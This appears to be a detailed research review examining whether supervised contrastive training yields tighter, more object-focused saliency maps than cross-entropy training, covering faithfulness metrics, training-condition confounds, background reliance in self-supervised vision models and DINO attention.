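On ImageNet-S50, SupCon maps change less than cross-entropy maps when the class being explained changes. The similarity between the map for the predicted class and the map for a randomly chosen class is 0.34 for SupCon and 0.20 for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, both values are close to zero, and the difference between them is no larger than the variation between runs. Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge that class-specificity is the exception to SupCon's generally better scores.

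This result is hard to interpret because a blank map for an absent class counts as class-specific, and the randomly chosen class is almost never in the picture. Gao and colleagues counted only 7 of 752 validation pictures that contain objects from two of the fifty classes.

The similarity measure, SSIM, also tends to score small maps as more similar, because they usually share more black background and its formula gives exactly 1 where both maps are black. This could raise SupCon's similarity between classes, where lower is better, and its similarity after noise, where higher is better. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet-S50, both scores rose, and similarity after noise went from 0.38 to 0.61.

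Map size can't explain all the stability scores, though. On CIFAR-10, the triplet networks' Eigen-CAM maps are slightly larger than SupCon's, yet more stable under noise (0.80 against 0.69). To separate stability from map size, one could compute SSIM only where at least one of the maps is bright.

### What the faithfulness scores can support

Pixel flipping shows the most impressive gain after compactness. With Grad-CAM, the score falls from 0.37 with cross-entropy to 0.27 with SupCon on CIFAR-10, and from 0.17 to 0.10 on ImageNet-S50. These drops are gains only if lower scores are better, as the paper's text states. The paper's formula implies the opposite, and if the formula is right, cross-entropy beats SupCon in all four comparisons.

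The formula is probably a misprint. If 0.10 were the average drop, the SupCon networks would keep most of their confidence on ImageNet-S50 until nearly the whole picture was gone, even with the most important pixels deleted first, which is hard to believe. By default, Quantus tracks the softmax probability and replaces deleted pixels with black, but the paper doesn't say whether it used those settings.

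If the scores measure the remaining confidence, the SupCon networks' confidence falls sooner as pixels are deleted. Suppose the probability of the predicted class starts at 0.9 and falls to zero in a straight line. An area of 0.17 under that line means the probability reaches zero after 38% of the pixels are deleted, and an area of 0.10 means it does so after 22%. A better map could cause this by putting important pixels earlier in the deletion order, but the network itself could also cause it in several ways without any improvement in the map.

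Lower confidence on the intact picture would shift the whole curve down. For example, if the cross-entropy networks start at an average of 0.98 on CIFAR-10, SupCon networks that start at 0.72 and lose confidence at the same relative rate would produce the entire gain. That starting confidence would be very low for networks that are right 95% of the time, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though it could explain part of it. Dividing each curve by its starting value would remove the effect, but the paper reports neither this correction nor the starting values.

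The number of regions that a network relies on also matters. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two tiny linear models whose correct attributions are known exactly. Each model adds up four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. If we delete the inputs in the correct order of importance, the outputs are

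$$0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ 0\quad\text{(average 0.25)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0\quad\text{(average 0.10)}$$

Both attributions are perfect, but the second model gets a much better score because it depends mostly on one input. If SupCon networks do rely on smaller regions, as their maps suggest, they would get better pixel-flipping scores even if their maps were no more faithful than cross-entropy maps. The better scores would then reflect the same compactness already seen in the maps.

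How a network combines evidence has a similar effect. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs only one input from each pair with a model that needs both. Even with the best possible deletion order, the average drop is 0.6 in the first model and 0.925 in the second, where every deletion breaks a pair or removes what is left of one. A network that needs both the head and the legs to recognise a dog will lose its prediction sooner than a network that needs only one of them.

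To correct for this, they find the best and worst scores that any deletion order can achieve for each network and input, then report where the map's score falls between them. When they tested this on twelve language models, it changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. Nobody seems to have done it for SupCon and cross-entropy. Searching over single pixels would take a lot of computation, but a ResNet-50 map has only 49 cells. Their approximate search, which keeps the five best orders at each step, would need about 6,000 predictions to estimate the best score and the same number for the worst.

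Robustness to damaged pictures can also move the score in either direction. Arrighi and colleagues cite earlier work that found contrastive networks better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A network that becomes less confident whenever a picture looks strange will get a better score as black pixels accumulate, wherever they are, but if it can still recognise a dog with half its body missing, its confidence will fall more slowly, giving it a worse score.

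The score seems to depend more on the network than on the map method. On CIFAR-10, the Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM scores are 0.37 and 0.36 for cross-entropy, 0.27 and 0.26 for SupCon, and 0.32 each for triplet loss. Switching the map method changes the score by at most 0.01, while switching from cross-entropy to SupCon lowers it by 0.10. Unless the two methods happen to rank the pixels in nearly the same order, most of the gain comes from how the networks respond to missing pixels in general.

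Deletion is also only one way to test faithfulness. It measures whether the prediction needs the highlighted pixels, but another test is whether those pixels are enough by themselves. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. If a network can recognise a cat from either its face or its tail, a map that highlights only the face passes the second test but does badly on the first, because the network can still recognise the cat from its tail after the face is deleted.

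Zhang, Jang and colleagues (2021) applied the second kind of test to SupCon networks in *ExCon*. They kept the 45% of pixels that Grad-CAM rated highest, masked the rest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. In their examples from CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in a hundred classes, the SupCon networks' confidence fell when the pictures were masked. Either the maps left out pixels that the predictions depended on, or the masking itself lowered the confidence.

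Their own method reduced the drop in confidence by adding masked images to the training. It used a masked image as a positive for the original if the network still classified it correctly. The resulting networks had better faithfulness scores on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. But because they had been trained on masked images, their scores could have improved even if their maps had not. The same doubt applies to the comparison of SupCon with cross-entropy, since a network that handles damaged images better can score higher without having more faithful maps.

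### Other comparisons of the two losses

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the comparison by Arrighi and colleagues. They name *ExCon* as the closest earlier study and describe it as self-supervised, but it uses class labels throughout. *ExCon* also has no cross-entropy baseline, so it can't show whether SupCon maps are tighter than cross-entropy maps.

Several other papers make similar comparisons, but they don't test the switch from cross-entropy to SupCon. *Exploration of Class Center for Fine-Grained Visual Classification* (2024) compares cross-entropy with a loss based on class centres, which, like SupCon, pulls embeddings of the same class together. In its Grad-CAM examples, cross-entropy maps of aircraft fall partly on complicated backgrounds, while maps from the new loss fall on the aircraft. This fits the idea that tighter clusters of embeddings go with tighter maps,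 but the evidence is a handful of pictures in a paper that promotes the new loss.

*Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (2021) applies a contrastive loss to the Grad-CAM maps themselves, so any change in the maps is a direct result of training on them. In one image of a person with a fish, the baseline's map for the fish class covers both, while the map from the network trained with this loss covers only the fish. In another example, the baseline highlights a whole bird and the new network highlights only its head, so a tighter map can also mean that less of the object contributes to the prediction.

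Medical imaging has no clean comparison either. *SCALP* (2021), a system that classifies and locates diseases in chest X-rays, trains on a weighted sum of cross-entropy and a contrastive loss, so its results can't show the effect of each loss separately. *Detection of Bone Metastases on Bone Scans through Image Classification* compares SupCon with ordinary supervised training and reports that SupCon improved one network's accuracy from 93.39% by 2.6%. Its plots of the embeddings show how well the network separates scans with and without metastases, but not which parts of a scan it relies on.

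*Novel loss functions for ensemble-based medical image classification* used several variants of standard classification losses, but not SupCon, to train networks to recognise pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. It shows Grad-CAM examples for the five best networks, each trained with a different loss, and the map highlights the diseased region in every example.

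## Does the difference remain when training conditions are matched?

Nobody seems to have compared SupCon and cross-entropy maps while keeping everything except the loss the same. Arrighi and colleagues used a different training recipe for each loss, and at least one of the differences, the longer SupCon training on CIFAR-10, probably makes maps smaller by itself. The best-matched experiment compares losses related to these two, and the type of loss clearly changed the maps on only one of its three datasets.

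Training each loss with its own recipe makes sense for comparing complete methods, since people who use SupCon usually adopt its stronger data augmentation too. But it makes it hard to tell whether the loss caused the result. The table lists each setting as cross-entropy / SupCon.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-S50 |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs (passes over the training data) | 200 / 500 | 160 / 160 |
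| Batch size | 128 / 256 | 512 / 512 |
| Optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) | SGD / SGD | AdamW / RAdam |
| Learning rate (the size of each update) | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) | 0.0005 / 0.0001 | 0.0001 / 0.0001 |
| Crops | mild / strong | same |
| Random colour changes and greyscale | no / yes | no / yes |
| Random blur | no / no | no / yes |

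### Training length

On CIFAR-10, the SupCon networks trained for 2.5 times as many epochs as the cross-entropy networks. Their batches were twice as large, so they had only about 98,000 weight updates against 78,000. But they trained on 25 million images against 10 million, or 50 million counting both altered copies of each image.

Longer training seems to make saliency maps more concentrated even when the loss function stays the same. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet for between 30 and 300 epochs, with many different distributions of crop size. The entropy of the maps fell as training got longer, whatever the crops, although Chou had expected the crops to affect how concentrated the maps were. The fall in entropy appeared with Grad-CAM and two other map methods, and generally with a second optimiser too. Chou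 has no explanation for it, and the networks were transformers rather than ResNets, but SupCon's extra epochs could well be part of the reason its maps are smaller on CIFAR-10.

Differences in training conditions probably don't explain all of the difference in saliency maps. On CIFAR-10, the triplet networks trained for 500 epochs with batches of 256, as the SupCon networks did, but their Grad-CAM maps were only slightly smaller than those of the cross-entropy networks. On ImageNet-S50, networks trained for 160 epochs with every loss, and SupCon's maps were still much smaller than cross-entropy's. The ImageNet-S50 conditions weren't perfectly matched, however, because a SupCon network processes two copies of each image per epoch.

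### Image alterations

Differences in augmentation, the random alteration of pictures during training, are harder to dismiss as a possible cause. For cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, Arrighi and colleagues shifted each picture by up to four pixels, which leaves at least 77% of it in view. For SupCon, they cropped each picture to a region that could be as small as 20% of the original and enlarged it to full size.

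A small crop of a training image could shift the saliency map toward the object or toward the background. If a crop of a dog photo shows only the ear, the network has to learn to recognise dogs from small parts. If it shows only grass, the network learns to associate grass with dogs.

*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) found that training with crops and flips can make context matter more to a classifier. It compared ResNet-18 networks trained with and without crops and flips on a 17-class task drawn from ImageNet, with all other settings the same. Adding a spider web to random pictures raised the networks' confidence in "spider" by 15% on average with crops and flips and by 1% without them. If the strong crops have the same effect under SupCon, they would move the CIFAR-10 maps towards the context, but the example pictures seem to show the opposite. Chou's networks also showed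 no link between crop size and map size, and both losses used the same crops on ImageNet-S50, so crops are a poor explanation for the smaller maps.

The colour changes are a more likely explanation. If a network learns from pictures with random colours, some of them grey, it can't rely much on blue sky to recognise an aeroplane. It may then rely more on the aeroplane itself, which would shrink the map and move it onto the object. Blur removes fine texture, so I would guess it makes the network rely more on larger shapes, whether or not they belong to the object. These are conjectures, and no experiment seems to have varied colour changes or blur while keeping the loss fixed and measured how much of the map falls on the object.

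In the nearest study, *An approach based on class activation maps*, Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025) trained every network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and added one of seven image alterations at a time, including colour jitter, blur and random crops. They correlated each network's Grad-CAM maps with those of a network trained on unaltered images. The median correlation was below 0.5 for every alteration, and many correlations were negative.

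Altering the pictures may not explain this apparently large effect. The study didn't train a second network on the unaltered pictures with a different random seed, and the maps of two such networks might also correlate at only 0.5. Each altered training set also contained the original pictures plus one altered copy of each, so those networks got twice as much training in the same 30 epochs. Correlation also doesn't measure which of two maps is tighter or closer to the object.

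### Optimiser, learning rate and accuracy

The optimiser and learning rate can also change the maps, but the direction of the change is unclear. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) analysed 30,000 small networks with randomly chosen training settings and found that the settings influenced the saliency maps. For some saliency methods, the settings influenced the map much more than the prediction.

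The learning rate can also change which cues a network uses. When Shah and colleagues added a small pattern resembling windows to CIFAR-10 pictures, confidence in "truck" rose by 7% in networks trained with a smaller learning rate and by 2% in those trained with a larger one. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) reports that a higher learning rate makes gradient-based explanations less stable when a network is retrained on slightly different data. SupCon was trained with the higher rate on CIFAR-10, but equal rates would not have made the comparison fair either, because the two losses produce gradients of different sizes.

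On ImageNet-S50, the triplet networks used the same optimiser (RAdam), learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as the SupCon networks, yet the triplet networks' maps were larger. RAdam is therefore not enough to produce tight maps, although it might still contribute.

SupCon's lower accuracy on ImageNet-S50 is the one difference that would probably scatter its maps, because it suggests weaker features. Its maps were still tighter than cross-entropy's. Accuracy may not affect the maps much, though. Among Chou's 30-epoch networks, accuracy ranged from about 65% to 71% depending on the crops, but the crops had no visible effect on the entropy of the gradient maps. Dorneles and colleagues also found that their map comparisons changed very little when one or both networks misclassified the picture.

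That leaves the colour changes and blur as the most serious alternative explanation on ImageNet-S50. On CIFAR-10, both the colour changes and the longer training could have contributed to the difference.

### Fourteen losses under one protocol

*Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (Kobs, Steininger and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of these problems. It uses networks that Musgrave and colleagues had trained with 14 metric learning losses, which teach a network to place images of the same class close together in an embedding space. All the networks had the same architecture, training conditions and automatic search for good settings, and the losses performed about equally well.

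Nine of the 14 losses are ranking losses, which compare images with one another, as SupCon does. The other five are classification losses, which compare each image with one or more learned vectors per class. One of these, normalized softmax, is close to cross-entropy. The loss most similar to SupCon is NT-Xent, a ranking loss that also applies a softmax to similarities between images.

These networks have no logits to explain, so Kobs and colleagues feed the network the picture $I$ and a completely black image, and measure the distance $d$ between the two embeddings. The map is the gradient of that distance with respect to the picture's pixels:

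$$s(I)=\frac{\partial\, d\big(f(I),\,f(I_{\text{black}})\big)}{\partial I}$$

A pixel gets a high value if changing it slightly would noticeably move the picture's embedding toward or away from the black image's embedding. To reduce noise in the map, they average the gradients over several copies of the picture with random noise added. They then take absolute values, average over the three colour channels, cap the top 1% of values and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. To compare two networks, they correlate their maps of the same picture pixel by pixel and average the correlations over all test pictures.

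The three datasets are Stanford Online Products (photographs of items for sale on eBay), Cars196 (car models) and CUB200 (bird species). The table gives the average correlations. The "starting network" is the network that all the training began from, already trained to classify ImageNet.

| Maps compared | Online Products | Cars196 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ranking losses | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
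| Two classification losses | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| One ranking, one classification | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Ranking loss and starting network | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Classification loss and starting network | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

On Online Products, two losses produce more similar saliency maps when they belong to the same family. The correlation is between 0.57 and 0.69 for every pair from the same family, and between 0.43 and 0.55 for every pair from different families. Both families' maps are also closer to the starting network's than to each other's, which suggests that the two kinds of loss changed the network in different ways.

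Kobs and colleagues make each loss's saliency maps using that loss's own distance, but the choice of distance doesn't seem to explain why the maps differ. NT-Xent and CosFace, a classification loss, both use cosine similarity, yet their maps correlate at only 0.52. NT-Xent's maps correlate more strongly, at 0.63, with those of triplet loss, which uses Euclidean distance.

On the other two datasets, the families are almost indistinguishable. The CUB200 result is weak evidence that the loss doesn't matter, because the maps hardly changed from those of the starting network under any loss. The Cars196 result is more informative, because training changed the maps by a fair amount and in much the same way under every loss. The effect of the loss therefore depends on the dataset, and nobody has shown why it appears on Online Products. Online Products has far more classes than the other two datasets,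 22,634 against about 200, with only about five pictures in each.

The difference is also smaller between NT-Xent and normalized softmax, the losses closest to SupCon and cross-entropy. Their saliency maps correlate at 0.54 on Online Products, while NT-Xent's maps correlate at 0.57 to 0.63 with those of the other ranking losses. Kobs and colleagues don't report how well the maps agree between two training runs with the same loss, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement is due to chance.

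A correlation doesn't show which map is on the object. In the example pictures, Kobs and colleagues saw sharper local highlights with ranking losses, while classification losses gave broader highlights that seemed to include more background. This matches the pattern in Arrighi and colleagues' examples, but there were no object outlines to check it against.

Another test of the background's influence used 100,000 computer-generated pictures of cars. Each picture combined a car model, a viewing angle, a lighting direction and colours for the car and background, all chosen independently. If embeddings of pictures with the same background colour cluster together, the background must be influencing the network. The clustering score is 0 for random embeddings. For the three components of background colour (hue, saturation and brightness), it averaged 1.6, 1.5 and 2.2 with ranking losses and 2.2,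 2.2 and 2.5 with classification losses. These differences are statistically significant but tiny compared with the scores of around 57 for the car model.

The classification losses were also more sensitive to the colour of the car itself, so the difference may reflect sensitivity to colour in general rather than how much the models rely on the object or its context. The difference nearly disappears between the two losses of most interest here, NT-Xent (scores of 1.6, 1.5 and 2.2) and normalized softmax (1.7, 1.8 and 2.3).

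It is uncertain how far these results apply to SupCon and plain cross-entropy, since neither was among the 14 losses. All the networks started from the same ImageNet weights, whereas Arrighi and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Starting from the same weights probably makes the maps more alike, and pretraining can also change how context affects predictions. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, adding a human face to the background raised confidence in "landbird" by 4% in pretrained networks and lowered it by 1% in networks trained from scratch. Pixel-level gradients also tend to pick out edges whatever the network has learned, which could inflate all the correlations. Arrighi and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly to avoid this problem.

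### An experiment that would isolate the loss

The most useful addition to the existing comparison would be cross-entropy networks trained with SupCon's augmentation. Let $m$ be the average map score, such as entropy or the share of the map on the object. The difference that Arrighi and colleagues measured is then the sum of two parts:

$$m_{\text{SupCon, strong}}-m_{\text{CE, mild}}=\big(m_{\text{SupCon, strong}}-m_{\text{CE, strong}}\big)+\big(m_{\text{CE, strong}}-m_{\text{CE, mild}}\big)$$

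The difference between SupCon with strong augmentation and cross-entropy with mild augmentation can be split into the effect of the loss under strong augmentation and the effect of augmentation under cross-entropy. On ImageNet-S50, training five more networks with cross-entropy and strong augmentation would be enough to estimate both, provided they also used SupCon's optimiser. Adding SupCon with mild augmentation would cover all four combinations of loss and augmentation and show whether the effect of the loss depends on the augmentation.

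Cross-entropy training should use two altered copies of each picture, as supervised contrastive training does, so that both methods use the same number of images and updates. It is better to tune the learning rate separately for each loss, with the same number of trials.

Equal accuracy is harder to arrange. Stopping the cross-entropy networks when they reach SupCon's accuracy would shorten their training, which Chou's results suggest would widen their maps. A safer method is to save each network at regular intervals and plot its map scores against both accuracy and training length. If SupCon's maps are tighter at every accuracy and every training length, neither factor can explain the difference. The main scores should use only pictures that all the networks classify correctly.

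The cross-entropy backbones also need a fresh linear probe, trained the same way as SupCon's. The images need object outlines, and the localisation scores need a baseline that accounts for centred objects.

Five seeds per combination are plenty for measuring map size. For the share on the object, the number of seeds should depend on how much the first few runs vary. Comparing networks that differ only in their seed would also provide the baseline missing from both Kobs and colleagues and Dorneles and colleagues. The experiment needs more than one dataset because the loss mattered on Online Products but not on Cars196.

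## Do contrastive losses without labels also favour the object?

Self-supervised contrastive learning uses no labels, so an image's only positive example is an altered copy of itself. Early studies mostly found that networks trained this way relied on the background more than networks trained with cross-entropy, which suggests that a contrastive loss alone does not make networks concentrate on objects.

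### Background-heavy maps in early contrastive networks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined three networks trained with contrastive losses and no labels in *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. InstDisc treats every picture as its own class, CMC matches a picture's lightness to its colours, and MoCo compares each picture with a long queue of embeddings from earlier batches. Zhao and colleagues trained a linear probe on each network and mapped the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. They also looked up each picture's three nearest neighbours in the embedding space.

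In many of the images misclassified by networks trained without labels, the gradients spread over the background, and the nearest neighbours shared the background rather than the object. A supervised network's gradients were concentrated on the object, and its nearest neighbours showed similar objects.

The figures can't show how common this is, because they contain selected mistakes. A network that relies on backgrounds will fail where the background misleads it, so its errors overstate how much it usually relies on them. MoCo was also less accurate on ImageNet than the supervised network (60.6% against 77.7%), and the paper doesn't describe a matching set of pictures that only the supervised network gets wrong. It also doesn't measure how much of each map falls on the object.

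The proposed explanation is that the two crops in a positive pair usually share some background. If both crops of a cow photograph contain meadow, recognising the meadow helps the network match them. The random alterations affect cow and meadow alike, and nothing in the loss discourages the network from using the background. With class labels, the meadow is less useful because it also appears behind horses and sheep. Zhao and colleagues therefore hypothesise that labels drive a network to locate objects.

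They also measured how much each kind of training depends on the alterations, adding one at a time and recording the accuracy on ImageNet:

| Alterations so far | MoCo, no labels | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | 6.4% | 70.9% |
| + crops | 40.4% | 77.5% |
| + colour changes | 56.9% | 77.4% |
| + random greyscale | 60.6% | 77.7% |

When added to flips, the other alterations contribute 54 points without labels and 7 points with them. So without labels, what the network learns to ignore depends largely on the alterations, and none of these four replaces the background.

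As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues estimated which pixels belonged to the object and, in 30% of cases, pasted the object onto a plain grey background. MoCo's accuracy rose to 62.8% with a hand-designed method of finding the object, and to 65.0% with BASNet, which reintroduces human labels because it was trained on about 10,000 pictures with annotated objects. Pasting every time cut the accuracy to 47.6%. The gains are consistent with the diagnosis, but the paper shows the effect on the saliency maps only in examples.

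### Accuracy on swapped backgrounds

A more direct test is to change the background and see whether the prediction changes. The Backgrounds Challenge does this with ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes. It pastes each object onto the background of another picture, from either the same class or a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two cases shows how much a network depends on the background matching the object's class.

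Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, ran this test on a supervised ResNet-50 and three self-supervised ones, trained with MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV. Of these three methods, only MoCo-v2, an improved version of MoCo, uses negatives. BYOL predicts the embedding of one altered copy of an image from the other copy, and SwAV predicts which cluster the other copy belongs to.

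They then trained BYOL and SwAV with some backgrounds replaced by random ones from other pictures. For MoCo-v2, they also added a negative with the anchor's own background but different content where the object had been, so matching pictures by their backgrounds raises the loss.

Two other studies tested MoCo networks trained on smaller datasets. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, blended new backgrounds into the training pictures. Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *CASTing Your Model*, trained on COCO's crowded scenes. Their method, CAST, uses an automatic method to find the salient region and requires each crop to include part of it. CAST also adds a loss that pulls the network's Grad-CAM map onto that region.

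| Study | Training | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryali and colleagues | Supervised | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| | MoCo-v2 | 81.8% | 70.7% | 11.1 |
| | MoCo-v2, swapped backgrounds | 87.9% | 84.1% | 3.8 |
| | BYOL | 86.2% | 79.6% | 6.6 |
| | BYOL, random backgrounds | 90.1% | 85.5% | 4.6 |
| | SwAV | 82.2% | 71.3% | 10.9 |
| | SwAV, random backgrounds | 86.3% | 77.0% | 9.3 |
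| Mo and colleagues | MoCo-v2 | 81.0% | 60.3% | 20.6 |
| | MoCo-v2, blended backgrounds | 84.1% | 66.9% | 17.2 |
| Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues | MoCo | 45.8% | 30.4% | 15.3 |
| | MoCo, constrained crops | 52.6% | 39.1% | 13.5 |
| | MoCo, full CAST | 54.4% | 39.9% | 14.5 |

In the comparison by Ryali and colleagues, MoCo-v2 and SwAV rely more on a suitable background than the supervised network does, but BYOL doesn't. This exception depends on how long BYOL is trained, since its gap grew to 9.1 points when they trained it for 1,000 epochs instead of 300.

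The supervised network trained with crops and flips only, while MoCo-v2 also used colour changes and blur. If colour changes and blur were enough to make a network rely less on the background, MoCo-v2 should have had the smaller gap. It did not, which is some evidence that they don't explain SupCon's tighter maps, though they could act differently when the positives come from labels.

Replacing backgrounds barely changed the supervised network's ImageNet accuracy, raising it from 76.4% to 76.6% at best. It also didn't help RotNet, a self-supervised method that learns to predict how far a picture has been rotated, without comparing pictures. Ryali and colleagues suggest that new backgrounds help most when a loss compares pictures, because the network can otherwise use the background as a shortcut for matching them.

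CAST gives a reason for caution in inferring what a network relies on from its saliency map. Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps of the similarity between two crops of a photograph. In one example, the network uses the grass to match two views of a dog. The average overlap between the maps and the salient regions was 0.24 for plain MoCo, 0.24 with constrained crops and 0.41 when a loss on the maps was added. A rise is unsurprising, since this loss trains the network to produce exactly this overlap.

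On random backgrounds, though, constrained crops raised accuracy by 8.7 points without shifting the saliency maps. Adding the map loss shifted the maps a lot but raised accuracy by only another 0.8 points. It helped more when the object was shown alone on black, raising accuracy from 33.7% with constrained crops to 43.3%. So the map loss seems to have improved recognition of the object itself more than it reduced the harm from a misleading background.

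### How ContraCAM finds objects in these networks

Mo and colleagues also showed that a contrastive network can depend heavily on backgrounds and still contain good information about where the object is. Their method, ContraCAM, is Grad-CAM with a different score. Instead of a logit, it explains how well the network tells a picture $x$ apart from the other pictures $x_n$ in a batch. If the picture's similarity to itself is 1, the score is

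$$s(x)=\log\frac{e^{1/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau}+\sum_n e^{\text{sim}(x,x_n)/\tau}}$$

The score rises as the picture becomes less similar to the others. A channel gets a positive weight if more activity in it would raise the score, and a negative weight if more activity would lower it. ContraCAM sets the negative weights to zero before adding up the channels.

Suppose the picture shows a cat on a lawn and the batch contains several other lawns. Stronger activation in the grass channel makes the picture more similar to the other lawn pictures, so the channel gets a negative weight and drops out of the map. If the batch also contains another cat, some cat features get negative weights too. In ordinary Grad-CAM, these weights would cancel part of the evidence on the cat, but ContraCAM discards them. On bird photographs, this raised the average overlap with the object masks from 0.29 to 0.46.

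For networks trained on the nine-class set, ContraCAM maps from a MoCo-v2 network had an overlap of 0.43, compared with 0.51 for class maps from a supervised network. On flowers, ContraCAM did better, with 0.78 against 0.63. Part of its success may come from covering the regions it has found and searching again, up to ten times. It also highlights whatever is distinctive, including the branches in the bird photographs.

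MoCo-v2 networks trained on that nine-class set also lost 20.6 points when the backgrounds stopped matching the objects. The features can therefore locate an object while a classifier trained on them still uses the background. So maps from a linear probe and from ContraCAM can disagree without either being wrong.

### Object-shaped attention in DINO

The best-known counterexample is DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. It has neither labels nor negatives. A "student" network and a "teacher" network of the same design see different crops of one photograph, and each turns its crop into probabilities over a long list of outputs that have no assigned meaning. Training changes the student to match the teacher by minimising

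$$-\sum_k P_{\text{teacher}}^{(k)}\log P_{\text{student}}^{(k)}$$

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Two adjustments to the teacher's outputs stop both networks from giving the same answer for every picture. The loss is a cross-entropy whose targets come from the teacher instead of labels.

The main DINO networks are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and represent each patch with a vector called a token. An extra class token gathers information from the whole picture. Its attention weights, which set how much it takes from each patch, form a map without any gradient or class score. Caron and colleagues kept the patches that held 60% of the attention in the last layer and compared them with object outlines. The overlap was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for a supervised transformer and 22.0% for one with random weights.

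Other self-supervised methods did just as well in the same transformer design. MoCo-v2 scored 46.3%, SwAV 46.8% and BYOL 47.8%. So MoCo-v2 also produces object-shaped attention, even though its ResNets depended heavily on backgrounds, and using negatives makes no visible difference. DINO still scored 45.1% without small crops, so they don't explain the result either.

DINO's saliency maps should also be poor by the shared-background argument, because its positives, like MoCo's, are crops of the same photograph. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) suggests an opposing effect, that the main object stays most constant across the altered views. Both effects could occur, depending on the photograph. Most crops of a photograph with one large, centred object contain some of the object, and fewer contain any given strip of background, but two crops of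 a crowded scene may share only the setting.

The supervised network's low score also needs care, because it may depend on the layer measured. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways of training transformers, layer by layer. Up to the middle layers, the supervised network's attention matched objects about as well as the self-supervised networks' did. In later layers it broke up into sparse repeating patterns, perhaps because those layers handled classification rather than the layout of the scene. MAE and BEiT learn by filling in missing parts of pictures, which is not contrastive in any sense, yet their best attention maps matched objects about as well as DINO's.

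None of this shows that DINO's predictions depend mainly on objects. Attention shows where the class token collects information, and that information may have moved between patches in earlier layers. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) points out that earlier work found object information in the patch tokens without measuring how much a nearby object affects a background token. The result may also not apply to the ResNets in the SupCon comparison, since *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review, describes object-shaped attention as something convolutional networks lack.

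### What the newer models show

DINO's successors are stronger models overall but worse at separating objects from their surroundings without further training. Lin, Qin and colleagues traced the problem in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) by giving the networks pictures of pure noise. Although noise has no layout, the features of DINOv2 and DINOv3 formed smooth or grid-like patterns across the patches. The patterns were faint in the original DINO.

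The same patterns dominate the features of real photographs. In the medium-sized DINOv3, 2% of the feature directions account for 65% of the variance, so a method that groups similar patches picks out the pattern instead of the object. When Lin and colleagues scaled those directions down, the share of photographs in which the method found an object rose from 42.5% to 68.1% for DINOv3, and from 47.7% to 65.4% for DINOv2. The features therefore already contained information about the objects. Eigen-CAM could fail in the same way on such a network, because it maps the direction with the most variance.

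The cause seems to be an additional loss on individual patches, which trains the network to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Lin and colleagues trained transformers with the same data, design and schedule. The noise patterns stayed strong to the last layer only with this patch loss, and faded with DINO's whole-picture loss alone. Neither loss uses labels or negatives, so how a loss trains individual patches can matter a great deal even when the use of labels and negatives doesn't change.

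There is less evidence on how much current models rely on backgrounds. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on frozen features with one picture per class, then tested them on pictures where the usual link between class and background no longer held. With randomly chosen training pictures, DINOv2 scored 68.1% and MoCo-v3 scored 31.8% on Spawrious, a set of dog breeds in varied settings. MoCo-v3 did better on Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water, scoring 67.4% to DINOv2's 57.1%.

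These scores are erratic because each class has only one training picture, and DINOv2 learned from far more data than MoCo-v3. The Waterbirds scores are especially hard to trust. MoCo-v3's best score there, with synthetic training pictures, is 77.8% with no variation between runs. Land birds also make up 77.8% of the standard test set, so the classifier probably labelled every picture "land bird".

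### Which pictures count as positives

Whether a loss is contrastive is a poor guide to which parts of an image the network relies on. Even the term is unsettled, since Walmer and colleagues class DINO as contrastive although it has no negatives. Ryali and colleagues kept MoCo-v2's loss and network and changed only the pictures being compared, by swapping their backgrounds. The gap fell from 11.1 points to 3.8, below that of the supervised network. When they built up the method in steps, new backgrounds in the anchor and positive raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.7% to 69.1%, and adding a negative with a matching background raised it to 69.7%. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from the positives, but Ryali and colleagues don't report the gap for each step.

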